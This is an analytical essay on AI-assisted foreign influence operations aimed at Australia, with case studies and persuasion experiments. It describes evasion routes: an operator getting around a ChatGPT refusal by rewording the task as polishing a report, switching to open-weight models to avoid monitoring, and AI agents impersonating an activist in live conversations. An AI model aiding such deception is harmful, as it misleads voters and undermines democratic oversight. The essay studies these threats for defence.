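AI companies can push the price back up by closing the accounts of operators they catch. Musser found that this is much less effective once a decent open-weight model is available. Suppose the first worker gets usable drafts 45 per cent of the time from an open-weight model, instead of 50 per cent from the monitored one. A usable post then costs 47 cents instead of 42. If monitoring adds more than five cents a post, the operator can save money by switching, so monitoring can never cost them more than that. Musser estimated that with an open-weight model 90 per cent as good as the monitored one, perfect monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts.

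In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report that described a very similar campaign. The user's other reports mentioned Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, running on the operation's own machines.

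### Cheap posts and small audiences

Cheaper posts don't guarantee a lower cost per reader. Anthropic reports that most of the content it found drew little or no authentic engagement. OpenAI found the Takaichi campaign's videos on YouTube with no more than four views each, and the most popular image it could find on the art site Pixiv had 108 views.

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. Category one is for content confined to a single community on one platform. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) puts two campaigns of Chinese origin in that category. The French agency's network reached category two because its sites and accounts spanned several platforms but mostly amplified each other.

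The more successful operations generally relied on outlets that already had an audience. The one in the Central African Republic reached category four because a local radio station broadcast its material every day. OpenAI gave the same rating to a Russian operation whose Facebook pages had few followers, after African news websites published its articles under the name of a "Dr Manuel Godsin", who doesn't seem to exist. In both cases AI helped to write the material, but an editor or a station manager put it in front of the public.

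Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, similarly describes operators from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia using AI for research, drafting and adapting material to local audiences. It reports no "breakthrough capabilities" from this use. Graphika, a social media analysis company, studied nine established operations and found that all had adopted generative AI. NBC News' *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025) summarises Graphika as finding that they often used it badly.

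These cases may not be typical. Anthropic stopped several of its nine operations before they could build an audience, so their small audiences partly reflect early detection. An AI company also sees only its own customers, and a competent intelligence service running an open-weight model on its own computers will not appear in anyone's threat report. The companies also benefit from looking vigilant and from suggesting that misuse of their products does limited harm, and one of the two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June attacked the data centres its business depends on. These concerns don't make the view counts wrong, since anyone can look up the views on a video.

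Some operators may not mind if few real people read their posts. OpenAI thought one for-hire network, which defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, was built to create the appearance of engagement. If a client pays by the post and never checks who reads them, the contractor can make more money by using AI to write them.

### Why the old signs of fakery are fading

Readers could once spot many fake accounts by their clumsy English, repeated phrases or a profile picture that appeared elsewhere on the web. These signs have all become less reliable.

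The biggest change is in the language of fake posts. In *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, the propaganda researchers Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein explain that older fake accounts often misused slang or posted copied material, whereas generative AI can write convincingly for a particular community. An operator who has never been to Australia can now have AI write a complaint about rents in the voice of a nurse from Geelong.

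Copied text was a useful sign of a coordinated campaign. As *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains, people are more inclined to believe a claim they have met before, so campaigns would post one message from many accounts. Anyone could then search for the exact words and find the whole network. AI can express the same claim in a hundred different ways, so a campaign can repeat it without using identical text. Musser thought this was a real improvement in quality that the cost figures leave out.

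AI also makes fake profile photographs harder to trace. OpenAI's investigators could find the picture of "Dr Godsin" on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg because the operators had taken a real person's photograph. An AI-generated face has no original to find, and many of the commenting accounts in the network the French agency described used one. Voices are also becoming unreliable. Google found that Operation Overload had joined part of a genuine news report to a false montage, with a voiceover that closely matched the journalist's voice and was probably a clone.

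Experiments confirm that people are bad at recognising machine-written text. In one series, Williams and colleagues asked 2,340 people in Britain to tell election disinformation written by humans from text generated by 13 AI models. For most of the models released since 2022, participants failed more than half the time to identify the AI text. Text from two models passed as human more often than human-written text did.

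In an earlier experiment that Williams and colleagues summarise, Spitale and colleagues showed tweets to 697 people in Australia and four other English-speaking countries. The participants couldn't distinguish GPT-3's tweets from those of real users. They were also slightly worse at recognising that a tweet was false when AI had written it, scoring 0.89, compared with 0.92 for false tweets by real users. However, another study in the same review found that readers considered AI-generated fake news less accurate than fake news written by people.

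If anything, these results understate the problem today. The newest model Williams and colleagues tested came out in April 2024, and models have improved a lot since. The participants also knew they were looking for AI text, while people scrolling through Facebook generally aren't looking for it.

Software that detects AI-written text can flag more human comments than AI ones when real people wrote nearly all the comments, even if its error rate is low. Suppose a foreign operation used AI to write 100 of the 10,000 comments on an Australian news story, and real people wrote the rest. A detector that catches 90 per cent of AI text and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human text would flag 90 comments from the operation and 495 from ordinary Australians, so about 85 per cent of its flags would be wrong. A platform could use the flags to decide which comments to check first, but it couldn't fairly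 delete every flagged comment.

Even a perfect detector of AI-generated text couldn't tell from a post's wording whether a foreign power is behind it, because plenty of honest people use AI to write. A migrant who asks a chatbot to tidy up a comment on Australian politics, for example, is not engaging in foreign interference. Hanley and Durumeric estimated that between January 2022 and May 2023 the number of AI-generated articles rose by 474 per cent on disinformation sites and by 57 per cent on mainstream ones.

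### What investigators can still see

Investigators can use evidence other than the text. In September 2025, the French agency's websites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. About 70 supposedly independent newsrooms shared hosting, and most of the accounts that commented on their stories were created in the same two months.

The language in these campaigns still contains occasional errors. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed think tank in Israel, the International Burke Institute, which published an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia. One article on its website called Germany's former government the "Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, so a machine probably translated the article from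 Russian or a related language and left that word untranslated. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The site credited one of them, on migration policy, to an Australian professor of food science.

Using a commercial AI model can make an operation easier to recognise, at least for the company that provides the model. ChatGPT had written only the institute's social media posts, but those posts led OpenAI to the think tank. The police-linked user in China revealed far more by asking ChatGPT to polish internal reports, which described thousands of fake accounts and over a hundred tactics. Anthropic says it can sometimes spot an operation while people are still planning it, before social media platforms have anything to detect.

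Finding out who ordered an operation is harder. Anthropic could name the French agency but couldn't confirm who its clients were, and found no evidence that any government had directed the work. Several other operators told Claude to remove the names of state media from articles before republishing them as independent news. If more governments buy influence from contractors, investigators will more often be able to prove that a network is fake but not that a foreign power paid for it.

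### Groups of AI personas

In most of these cases, a person still gave the model each task. An AI agent can keep working without new instructions, remember what it did last week and respond when people reply. DiResta and Goldstein expect agents to allow more responsive fake personas and trolling that adapts to its targets.

Anthropic found an early form of automated deception in a network it linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group. People in the network shared an AI agent with a long-term memory, so it could keep producing material without someone directing every session. They had it study about 8,400 posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with his contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI. Humans were still in charge, and a committee approved content, but the agent did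 work that used to limit how many people a network could deceive at once.

For Australia, this is arguably more worrying than a flood of posts. Much of the interference that ASIO describes targets particular people. To draw out a dissident's friends or cultivate a junior official, a foreign intelligence service has to keep up a believable conversation for weeks. One officer can manage a handful of these conversations, while an AI agent could manage hundreds, and the service would need only a few to succeed.

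The larger fear is that many AI agents will pose as a crowd, agreeing and arguing with one another and changing their message when it isn't working. Williams and colleagues describe a bandwagon effect, in which people start to believe a claim because so many others seem to. A crowd of agents could create that impression without the identical wording that used to reveal such campaigns. The newsletter writer endhitz, in *The robots are trying to destroy democracy, but first, a typo*, reports that the University of Southern California has demonstrated propaganda that runs autonomously, and that signs of the same approach had appeared among extremists six months earlier. The demonstration shows that the technique is possible, but not how well it would work against a platform's defences or on real people.

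Coordinated accounts also leave traces, whether people or programs run them. Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace of the Iranian exiles' network, which helped show that accounts with no visible connection belonged together. Agents that share instructions are likely to behave similarly, and a platform can look for accounts that appear together and repeatedly boost the same posts.

A crowd of agents would also start with no followers except each other. The closest example in Anthropic's cases is a platform that a Turkish company built to sell election manipulation in Malaysia. It ran about a thousand fake accounts on X, and someone asked it for a million artificial views in support of the prime minister. Its own dashboards recorded millions of views for one senior official, but Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had spread to real communities.

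## Which AI-assisted foreign operations have been found in Australia?

Most of the foreign-run AI deception that journalists have traced on Australian Facebook appears to be run for profit. People in Sri Lanka and Vietnam invent quotes, faces and quarrels because angry readers bring in advertising money. Two other operations, one run from Iran and one connected to China, are more plausibly linked to a foreign state, and Wong's warning depends much more on those.

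### Deepfaked politicians and a Sri Lankan business

On 9 September 2026 the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported that Australian researchers had uncovered a foreign network of hundreds of Facebook pages with AI deepfakes of Australian politicians. According to the Lowy Institute's *Hostile influence peddling, slopaganda style*, which summarises the ABC's report, the network was linked to an influencer business in Sri Lanka, and 10 per cent of the network's pages were in Facebook's payment schemes.

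The 10 per cent figure can't show what every page was for, but it is compatible with a business, because pages can make money without being paid by Facebook. RMIT's *The Repost #10* (2026), a bulletin from the Melbourne university, describes earlier ABC findings about accounts that posted deepfakes of Australian politicians. Most of the accounts seemed to be trying to make money, and their most common method was to send readers to a fake news website full of advertisements. Some of the other 90 per cent of pages may also have been too new to have attracted enough followers to earn anything.

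Pauline Hanson, who leads the right-wing party One Nation, and the Sky News host Peta Credlin both told the ABC that members of the public had contacted them about the deepfakes of them. One of the Vietnamese accounts behind the deepfakes also created a Facebook group called "Team Pauline Hanson", which had almost 50,000 members before it disappeared. Some of those members may have been fake or lived overseas.

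### The Vietnamese pages

Some of the Vietnamese operators started with sport. Agence France-Presse's *'Industrial' clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics* (2026) describes more than a dozen Facebook pages with names like "Swimming Secrets" and "Tennis Triumph", which appeared in mid-2025 and imitated fan accounts. The operators mixed news about athletes with false stories, such as a claim that the swimmer Mollie O'Callaghan would skip the next Olympics if a transgender athlete could compete. Several pages had tens of thousands of followers by the time they switched entirely to Australian politics and began linking to websites full of AI-generated articles and advertisements. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed 13 pages.

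The switch from swimming to politics reveals little about the motive. A business would switch if politics drew more clicks, and a foreign intelligence service might use swimming to collect followers before starting on its real subject. The advertisements are better evidence, because an intelligence service has little need for them except as a disguise.

AAP FactCheck, the Australian news agency's verification desk, has followed fake political news pages through most of 2026. Reinwald (2026), in *The fake political news pages fooling countless Aussies*, found pages that posed as Australian news outlets and estimated their audience in the hundreds of thousands. Three weeks later, Summers (2026), in *Aussies targeted by fake reports of political squabbles*, searched parliament's official transcripts for exchanges that such pages had reported and couldn't find the quotes. The accounts were mostly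 overseas and, as far as Summers could tell, wanted engagement and money.

The trade continued after these investigations. A page called 365 Daily News began posting about Australian politics in August 2026, and on 26 September its operators claimed that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had called Credlin an "insult to Australian values". Albanese never said this, according to Elmas in *Foreign disinformation network targets Australians with fake breaking news*. The operators illustrated the post with a composite picture of the two and linked in the comments to a website crowded with advertisements. More than a dozen other foreign-run pages published similar posts. Elmas traced the operators of 365 Daily News to Vietnam using Facebook's transparency panel, which shows the country where a page's managers are.

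Several Indonesian accounts had posted the text of the Credlin story in April, five months before 365 Daily News used it. So the September operators probably copied an old fake instead of generating a new one with AI. They also didn't use AI to reword the text, so anyone who searched for the wording could have found the earlier versions.

The evidence of AI is clearer for Mood Space, another Vietnamese-run page in the same group. On 10 September its operators invented a televised row between Credlin and the environment minister, Murray Watt. Elmas, in *Foreign-run page spreads political disinformation*, noticed that both faces in the picture had an unnatural complexion and gave it to Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Gemini found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's image tools add to everything they produce. Checking for the watermark reliably catches careless operators, but a picture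 without it could still be AI-made, since operators can avoid it by using another company's software or an open-weight model.

The operators know little about Australian politics. On 9 September, 365 Daily News described Hanson confronting Wong about $82 million linked to Wong's department at a Senate Estimates hearing, where senators question officials about spending. There were no Estimates hearings that month. Many of the people who shared the story seem to have believed it anyway, and one added "More Labor corruption!"

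Wong is a regular target. AAP FactCheck's *Vietnam disinformation pages masquerade as Australian news sites* describes a false report that Barnaby Joyce, now a One Nation MP, had introduced a bill to restrict the places that people born overseas could hold in parliament. The operators aimed it at Wong, who was born in Malaysia. They were foreign and used AI, but apparently wanted to sell advertising.

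### Invented Australians arguing about immigration

Other pages run from Sri Lanka use AI to create people as well as quotes. "Inside Australia" posted videos of young women speaking passionately against immigration at protests, and some had more than a million views. AAP FactCheck's *Foreign Facebook page using AI-generated women to stir immigration outrage* cites unnatural mouth movements and garbled text as signs that the women don't exist. The RMIT bulletin mentions AI-generated videos from the same page in which Muslims and immigrants complain or demand special treatment, so its operators produced both the provocation and the angry response.

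A second page, "Australia Speaks", started in January 2026 and its clips have had millions of views. In one, a Muslim woman asks Australians to stop bringing their dogs to the park, and a commenter tells her to "go back to where you came from". The videos came with disclaimers that they were AI-made, as AAP FactCheck's *AI glitches expose fake videos of Muslims complaining about Australia* acknowledges. Wong warned that AI makes interference harder to recognise, but some of these viewers seem to have missed a fake that carried a label. (Comments are imperfect evidence of belief, because some may come from other fake accounts.)

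Sri Lankan operators also imitate ordinary news. In October, *Australian news sensationalised with clickbait AI images* (Summers) described a page called "Aussie News Today" whose operators passed off AI-generated images as photographs of breaking news. The events were real, so the page is harder to dismiss than one that reports an invented Senate hearing.

The same trade exists in Britain, where researchers have described it in more detail. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, identified 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups in a coordinated network based in Sri Lanka. ISD's *Hate for profit* puts their combined audience at 1.6 million and concludes that the operators wanted money and had no political aim. They created or repurposed most of the pages and groups in mid-2025, and renamed many older pages to suit British arguments about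 migrants.

Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation* describes an influencer who teaches the method to students, showing them how to earn from Meta's in-stream advertisements, subscriptions and performance bonuses. One grateful student posted an AI-generated picture of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, surrounded by cash. The article doesn't connect the influencer to the business behind the Australian deepfakes, but it makes a commercial explanation of the Australian pages more believable, because it shows that people can learn this trade without caring who governs Britain or Australia.

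### Iran's invented journalists

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts used from Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* calls the operation "Bogus Bylines". Miller's *Iran-Based Influence Network Used AI to Impersonate Western Journalists* (2026) reports that its operators invented seven Western journalists and published nearly 100 articles under their names in more than a dozen online outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), the operators posted more after the US-Iran war began in 2026.

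Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), a German-language report on OpenAI's findings, reports that the operators typed instructions in Persian and had ChatGPT check and rework their articles and write the covering letters to editors. They offered the articles to small and medium-sized outlets around the world and used VPNs to hide their location. To make the invented writers look real, they gave them biographies, mostly American, and accounts on Facebook, Instagram and X.

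One of the seven, "Alice Johnson", wrote about Australia. The ABC published an investigation of her work on 24 November, the day of Wong's speech, and Miller summarises it for Iran News Update, a website hostile to the Iranian government. In March 2026, Middle East Monitor published an article under Johnson's name that presented Australia's lack of an immediate plan to send warships to the Strait of Hormuz as a sign of division between Washington and its allies. About a month later, Geopolitical Monitor ran another, which presented a cut to Australian fuel tax as evidence that Western countries were paying for the war. Johnson's X account, since suspended, had more than 100 posts, including videos of protests in Sydney against a visit by Israel's president, Isaac Herzog.

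Miller writes that the operation "specifically targeted Australian public opinion". That is true of Johnson's two articles and some of her posts, but they were a small part of a campaign that produced nearly 100 articles. The available figures also don't show whether dozens or thousands of Australians read her work. Middle East Monitor had an estimated 22,000 visits from Australia in October, but that figure covers the whole site, seven months after the article came out. Its Facebook page, which shared the article, has more than two million followers, but there is no indication of how many are Australian or how many saw it.

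OpenAI found that the Iranian operators' social media comments, which they produced in batches in English and Persian, got limited engagement. In both the Iranian operation and a Russian one that OpenAI exposed in the same report, stories placed in established outlets seem to have reached more people than fake accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

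AI's contribution was mostly editorial. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists to send global media anti-US, Israel hoaxes* reports OpenAI's view that AI gave such operators more scale, efficiency, fluency and editorial ability. Fluency probably mattered most, because a clumsy pitch from a supposed American may make an editor suspicious. The 100 articles in about 15 months amount to fewer than two a week, which a couple of people with good English could manage without AI. AI therefore seems to have helped these operators more by supplying a skill they lacked than by speeding them up.

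Several facts suggest that the Iranian government was behind the operation. The operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports on their work, and people who write progress reports usually have a superior. Another of their invented names, "Michael Harrison", had come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. They also published on other people's websites, where they couldn't collect the advertising revenue, although an outlet might have paid them a fee. This is decent circumstantial evidence of an organisation with a political purpose, but it doesn't establish who gave the orders. The operators could have worked from Iran without working for its government.

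The case may be one of the unnamed disinformation operations that Reuters had expected Wong to cite. Miller reports that she was expected to raise it in parliament as an example of how foreign actors exploit AI, but gives the date as 25 November, the day after the speech.

### Fake accounts connected to China

In 2024 CyberCX, a cybersecurity company based in Australia, found a China-linked network whose operators used AI to run over 5,000 accounts. The company named it "Green Cicada". Researchers at the Media Forensics Hub, an American group that studies online deception, have since described another set of accounts that they say shares all the hallmarks of Green Cicada. Ella Murray, one of the researchers, told the news site Crikey that this second set was "an AI-powered troll farm" whose accounts pose as residents of democratic countries.

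Some of these accounts compare life in Australia and China, on subjects such as food, exercise habits and lifestyle, always in China's favour. These comparisons are unlikely to change anyone's vote, and a Chinese tourism office could make them openly. They are deceptive because the people supposedly posting them don't exist. Under the official definition, deception without threats counts as foreign interference only if it also harms Australia's interests. Whether lifestyle comparisons do so is debatable, but the harm would be much less debatable if the same accounts turned to an election.

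The figure of five thousand accounts indicates how much effort went into the operation, not how many people read their posts, as with the Turkish company's fake accounts in Malaysia. A connection to China also doesn't establish who is responsible, since a government department, a marketing company or a developer testing its software could run such accounts. Praise for China from thousands of fake foreign accounts makes a state sponsor more likely, because it's hard to see who else would pay for it.

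### Foreign deception without a foreign power

AAP FactCheck accurately calls the Vietnamese pages a "foreign disinformation operation". That is a different claim from "foreign interference", which under the Department of Home Affairs' test requires a foreign power to be involved. An entrepreneur in Vietnam who invents a quote from Albanese for advertising money is deceptive and arguably does some harm to Australia, but he isn't a foreign power.

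| Operation | What AI did | Reported size | Evidence about who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lankan deepfake network | Imitated politicians | Hundreds of Facebook pages | Links to an influencer business |
| Vietnamese political pages | Produced articles and pictures | More than a dozen pages at a time | Managers in Vietnam, links to websites with advertisements |
| Sri Lankan immigration and news pages | Created speakers and false news photographs | Some clips with over a million views | Managers in Sri Lanka, a similar commercial network in Britain |
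| Bogus Bylines | Edited articles, wrote to editors, drafted comments | Nearly 100 articles, at least two about Australia | Users in Iran, internal reports, a name from an earlier Iranian campaign |
| Green Cicada and the later accounts | Ran fake personas | More than 5,000 accounts in the first network | Connection to China, consistent praise for China |

Commercial and state-run operations call for different responses. If Meta stops paying a page and advertisers abandon the websites it links to, a business has no reason to continue, but an intelligence service that never expected a profit would hardly notice. A diplomatic protest might make a government reconsider, but it would be pointless, and rather insulting, to summon Vietnam's ambassador over a private advertising scheme. Counting every foreign-run page as interference would also make the threat look far bigger than the evidence supports,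 because profit-seekers produce so much of the material.

Siddharth Venkataramakrishnan of ISD has warned that commercial disinformation is "no less harmful" for lacking an ideology, the Tamil Guardian reports. He has a point, because an Australian Muslim who reads the comments under a fake video about dogs sees the same abuse whoever made the video and whatever their motive. That harm is a reason to act against these pages, but it does not make them interference.

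### Could a state hire the same people?

The Lowy Institute commentary on AI slop, which is content generated in bulk to attract attention, raises a more serious objection to the distinction. It argues that hostile actors can repurpose the systems commercial operators have built, and can disguise propaganda as slop so that investigators mistake it for another scheme to sell advertisements.

This would solve the main problem that AI leaves unsolved, finding an audience, because the commercial pages already have one. A foreign service that rented "Team Pauline Hanson" for a week before an election would have reached up to 50,000 people who had joined because they liked Hanson, without creating any accounts. The operator could have kept posting the usual material and added one extra story. An Australian who checked where the page's managers were would still have seen Vietnam listed as their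 location.

States already work through intermediaries, as Iran did in the 2024 arson attacks, and hiring a page owner is considerably easier than hiring an arsonist. The Tamil Guardian reports that Sam Stockwell of the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security in Britain sees financial motives and disinformation converging. However, he was talking about people who spread falsehoods for money, not about governments hiring them.

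The plan has risks for the state. The owner could take the money and post nothing, or sell the story to a journalist. Followers who came for made-up celebrity feuds may ignore a message about submarines. A payment also creates a record that police or an intelligence agency might find.

The Lowy commentary shows that a government could hire such operators, but its evidence from Asia is suggestive at most. In Singapore, journalists found TikTok accounts with AI-generated female presenters, shared voices and recycled scripts. The accounts mixed real news with false claims and portrayed the country as economically dependent on China. That consistent message looks more political than commercial, but consistency is an unreliable guide to motive, because the Sri Lankan pages are consistently hostile to migrants in two countries, apparently for money. A payment, contract or instructions from a government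 would be better evidence. For the Australian pages, the published findings point to advertising income as the motive. ASIO would have reason to look for a hidden client, but the findings don't justify assuming there is one.

### Which cases support Wong

Bogus Bylines is the best example of what Wong describes. The operators used AI to deceive editors and readers, they wrote about Australian policy in a conflict that involved their own country, and they likely had a state sponsor. The operation fits "harder to recognise" especially well, since editors at two publications accepted Alice Johnson as a real journalist. It is weaker evidence for "faster", because the operators placed few articles and OpenAI's remark about efficiency is a judgement rather than a measurement of what they saved. Green Cicada, with its thousands of automated personas, also fits if its connection to China turns out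 to be a connection to the Chinese government.

The commercial pages indirectly support Wong's warning. If someone in Sri Lanka with no stake in Australian politics can use AI to show an invented Australian woman to a million viewers, a foreign government could presumably do the same. But the pages don't show that a foreign government has done so in Australia, and the Vietnamese pages don't count as interference under the Australian government's own definition.

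Officials have linked the Iranian arson attacks and the pro-Russian influencers to foreign states. Both cases are evidence of foreign interference in Australia, but neither supports the claim that AI has made it cheaper, because the known methods were arson and human commentary.

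## Does AI-made content change what voters believe?

In experiments, a short conversation with an AI model noticeably changes people's political opinions, although most of the change fades within months. But the people in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money, whereas a foreign power has to get the attention of voters who are busy with something else. This difficulty is the main reason to doubt that AI propaganda sways many votes, but it is less of an obstacle to an operation that aims to spread distrust or reach a few particular people.

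An operation can affect what voters see, what they believe, how they vote and how much they trust other reports, and evidence of one effect isn't evidence of the others. Suppose a foreign power uses AI to invent a report that a candidate in Townsville plans to close the local hospital. Voters may see the report without believing it, and plenty of people vote for a candidate despite believing something bad about her. Voters who learn that the report was fake may also start to doubt real reports about hospitals. The view counts from the operations found in Australia measure only how often the content was seen.

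### Arguing with a chatbot

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments, published in *Science* as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They recruited 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for two to ten turns, and rated it again. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 issues and told each model which side to argue. On average, people ended up 9.4 points closer to the chatbot's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. That figure is the average shift on the scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides, since someone who moves from 30 to 39 still disagrees.

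In two similar experiments, chatbots changed opinions of candidates less than opinions on a ballot proposal. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate it argued for rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. In the other experiment, on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits, presumably because fewer people had made up their minds about psychedelics than about Trump.

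Vargiu and Nai point out that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Comparing chatbots with that figure overstates their advantage, because real advertisements compete with everything else on the screen. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested both on equally captive audiences in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Some of their 5,198 American participants watched a video of a teacher arguing for cheaper college fees for undocumented immigrants, while others discussed the idea with Anthropic's Claude. Support rose by about 13 percentage points in both groups. In a second experiment with 5,267 people, the chatbot was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

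Newer models have since been more persuasive than skilled humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions, offering prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did.

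The change in opinion shrinks a good deal once the conversation is over.

| Experiment | Topic | Effect straight afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 models | British policy issues | 9.4 points on average | 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect after a month |
| Lin and colleagues | Harris or Trump | 2 to 3 points | About a third after a month |
| Chen and colleagues | College fees for immigrants | About 13 percentage points more support | About 5 percentage points after five weeks |
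| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against experts | British policy issues | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

A foreign power would therefore influence an election most by talking to voters in the last weeks of the campaign. To turn Australians against AUKUS over several years, it would have to keep talking to them.

### What made the chatbots persuasive

The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In the 2025 experiments, models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results give little support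 to the popular fear that AI will exploit each voter's psychological weaknesses.

When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because a model they told to use fabricated information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A foreign power could probably be just as persuasive with a long list of true but one-sided claims, which would leave fact-checkers with little to correct.

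A secret operation would lose part of the advantage that AI had over the debaters. The AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, so an operator who wanted a fake persona to pass as a person would have to slow it down and shorten its messages. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Even with similar limits, the operator would still have the equivalent of a champion debater, and one that doesn't tire.

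AI companies can't reliably prevent this by refusing to serve propagandists. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers trained a second model to pick the most persuasive replies from a small open-weight model, which raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### Getting voters to listen

The median conversation in the contest with the debaters lasted 14 minutes, and someone scrolling through Facebook has not agreed to spend that long discussing immigration. Chen and colleagues tested how hard it is to find people who will. They bought ads through Meta, Facebook's parent company, offering a dollar to anyone who would talk to their chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 wrote at least two messages.

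They estimated that a chatbot costs US$48 to $74 for each person it persuades, compared with $100 for video advertising. But they assumed that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in the survey, while advertisements would be only 1 per cent as effective, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. With the experts' median guess of 14 per cent, advertising would cost only about $7 for each person it persuaded.

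A foreign power trying to swing an Australian seat would be limited more by the number of willing listeners than by money. Suppose the seat has 120,000 voters and one candidate leads by 1,000 votes, so the foreign power needs 501 of the leader's supporters to switch. Even at $74 each, they would cost about $37,000, which any government could afford. But Chen and colleagues calculated that showing their paid offer to 130 million Americans would yield about 57,000 votes, or one for every 2,280 people. At that rate, getting 501 votes would mean showing the offer to more than 1.1 million people, over nine times the number of voters in the seat. The calculation also favours the foreign power, because it treats changing someone's mind about college fees as equivalent to changing their vote.

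An ordinary post takes less effort to read than a conversation, but it also persuades less. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, which implies that the message alone moved people who had agreed to read it by about 7 points. Better AI may not make single messages much more persuasive. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 720 messages from 24 models and found that each increase in size brought less improvement.

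The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have focused too much on how persuasive each message is. Among the Russian-linked posts that OpenAI traced on X, one got over 2,600 times as many views as another, and no propagandist can make one post that many times as persuasive as another.

### The case against panic

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, think that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. False stories have always been plentiful, and their spread depends on demand, attention and distribution, which producing more stories does little to change. Most people don't look for false political news and have limited time for politics, and a story usually needs a politician, a broadcaster or a popular account to reach a large audience. Simon and Altay concluded that traditional sources of influence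 had mattered more than AI in the 2024 elections, for which many commentators had predicted widespread AI deception.

Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* makes a similar case and cites the Alan Turing Institute, which found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results. That finding doesn't rule out a small effect, because an election happens once, with no control group. If AI-made content had shifted the national vote by half a point, researchers would struggle to separate its effect from that of the economy or a bad debate. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, accept that the predicted catastrophe didn't happen in 2024 but warn against treating that success as a sign of stability.

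The sceptics' argument about distribution is better than their argument from 2024 because it doesn't depend on how good the models were that year. It also fits much of what has happened in Australia. The operators of "Team Pauline Hanson" found a large audience, but it was mostly people who had joined a group named after Hanson and probably liked her already. A fake quote may make those people angrier without changing how they vote.

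It would fit less well if the propaganda reached people through a chatbot they already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, some of them about politics. A foreign government that could influence a popular chatbot's answers wouldn't need to buy advertisements or build a following, and users would start the conversations themselves. The persuasion experiments are a closer guide to that situation than to a Facebook feed, although their chatbots were instructed to argue for one side. A commercial chatbot that did so openly would soon attract complaints.

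### Voting in Australia

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. This effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Supplying facts was the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

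This matters in Australia because voting is compulsory and about nine in ten enrolled people do it. Where voting is optional, a foreign power could help its preferred candidate by getting sympathisers to vote or opponents to stay home. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, up to 20,000 people received a call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. An Australian who followed that advice would risk a fine. AI could still get Australians to join a protest or sign a petition, which can affect policy.

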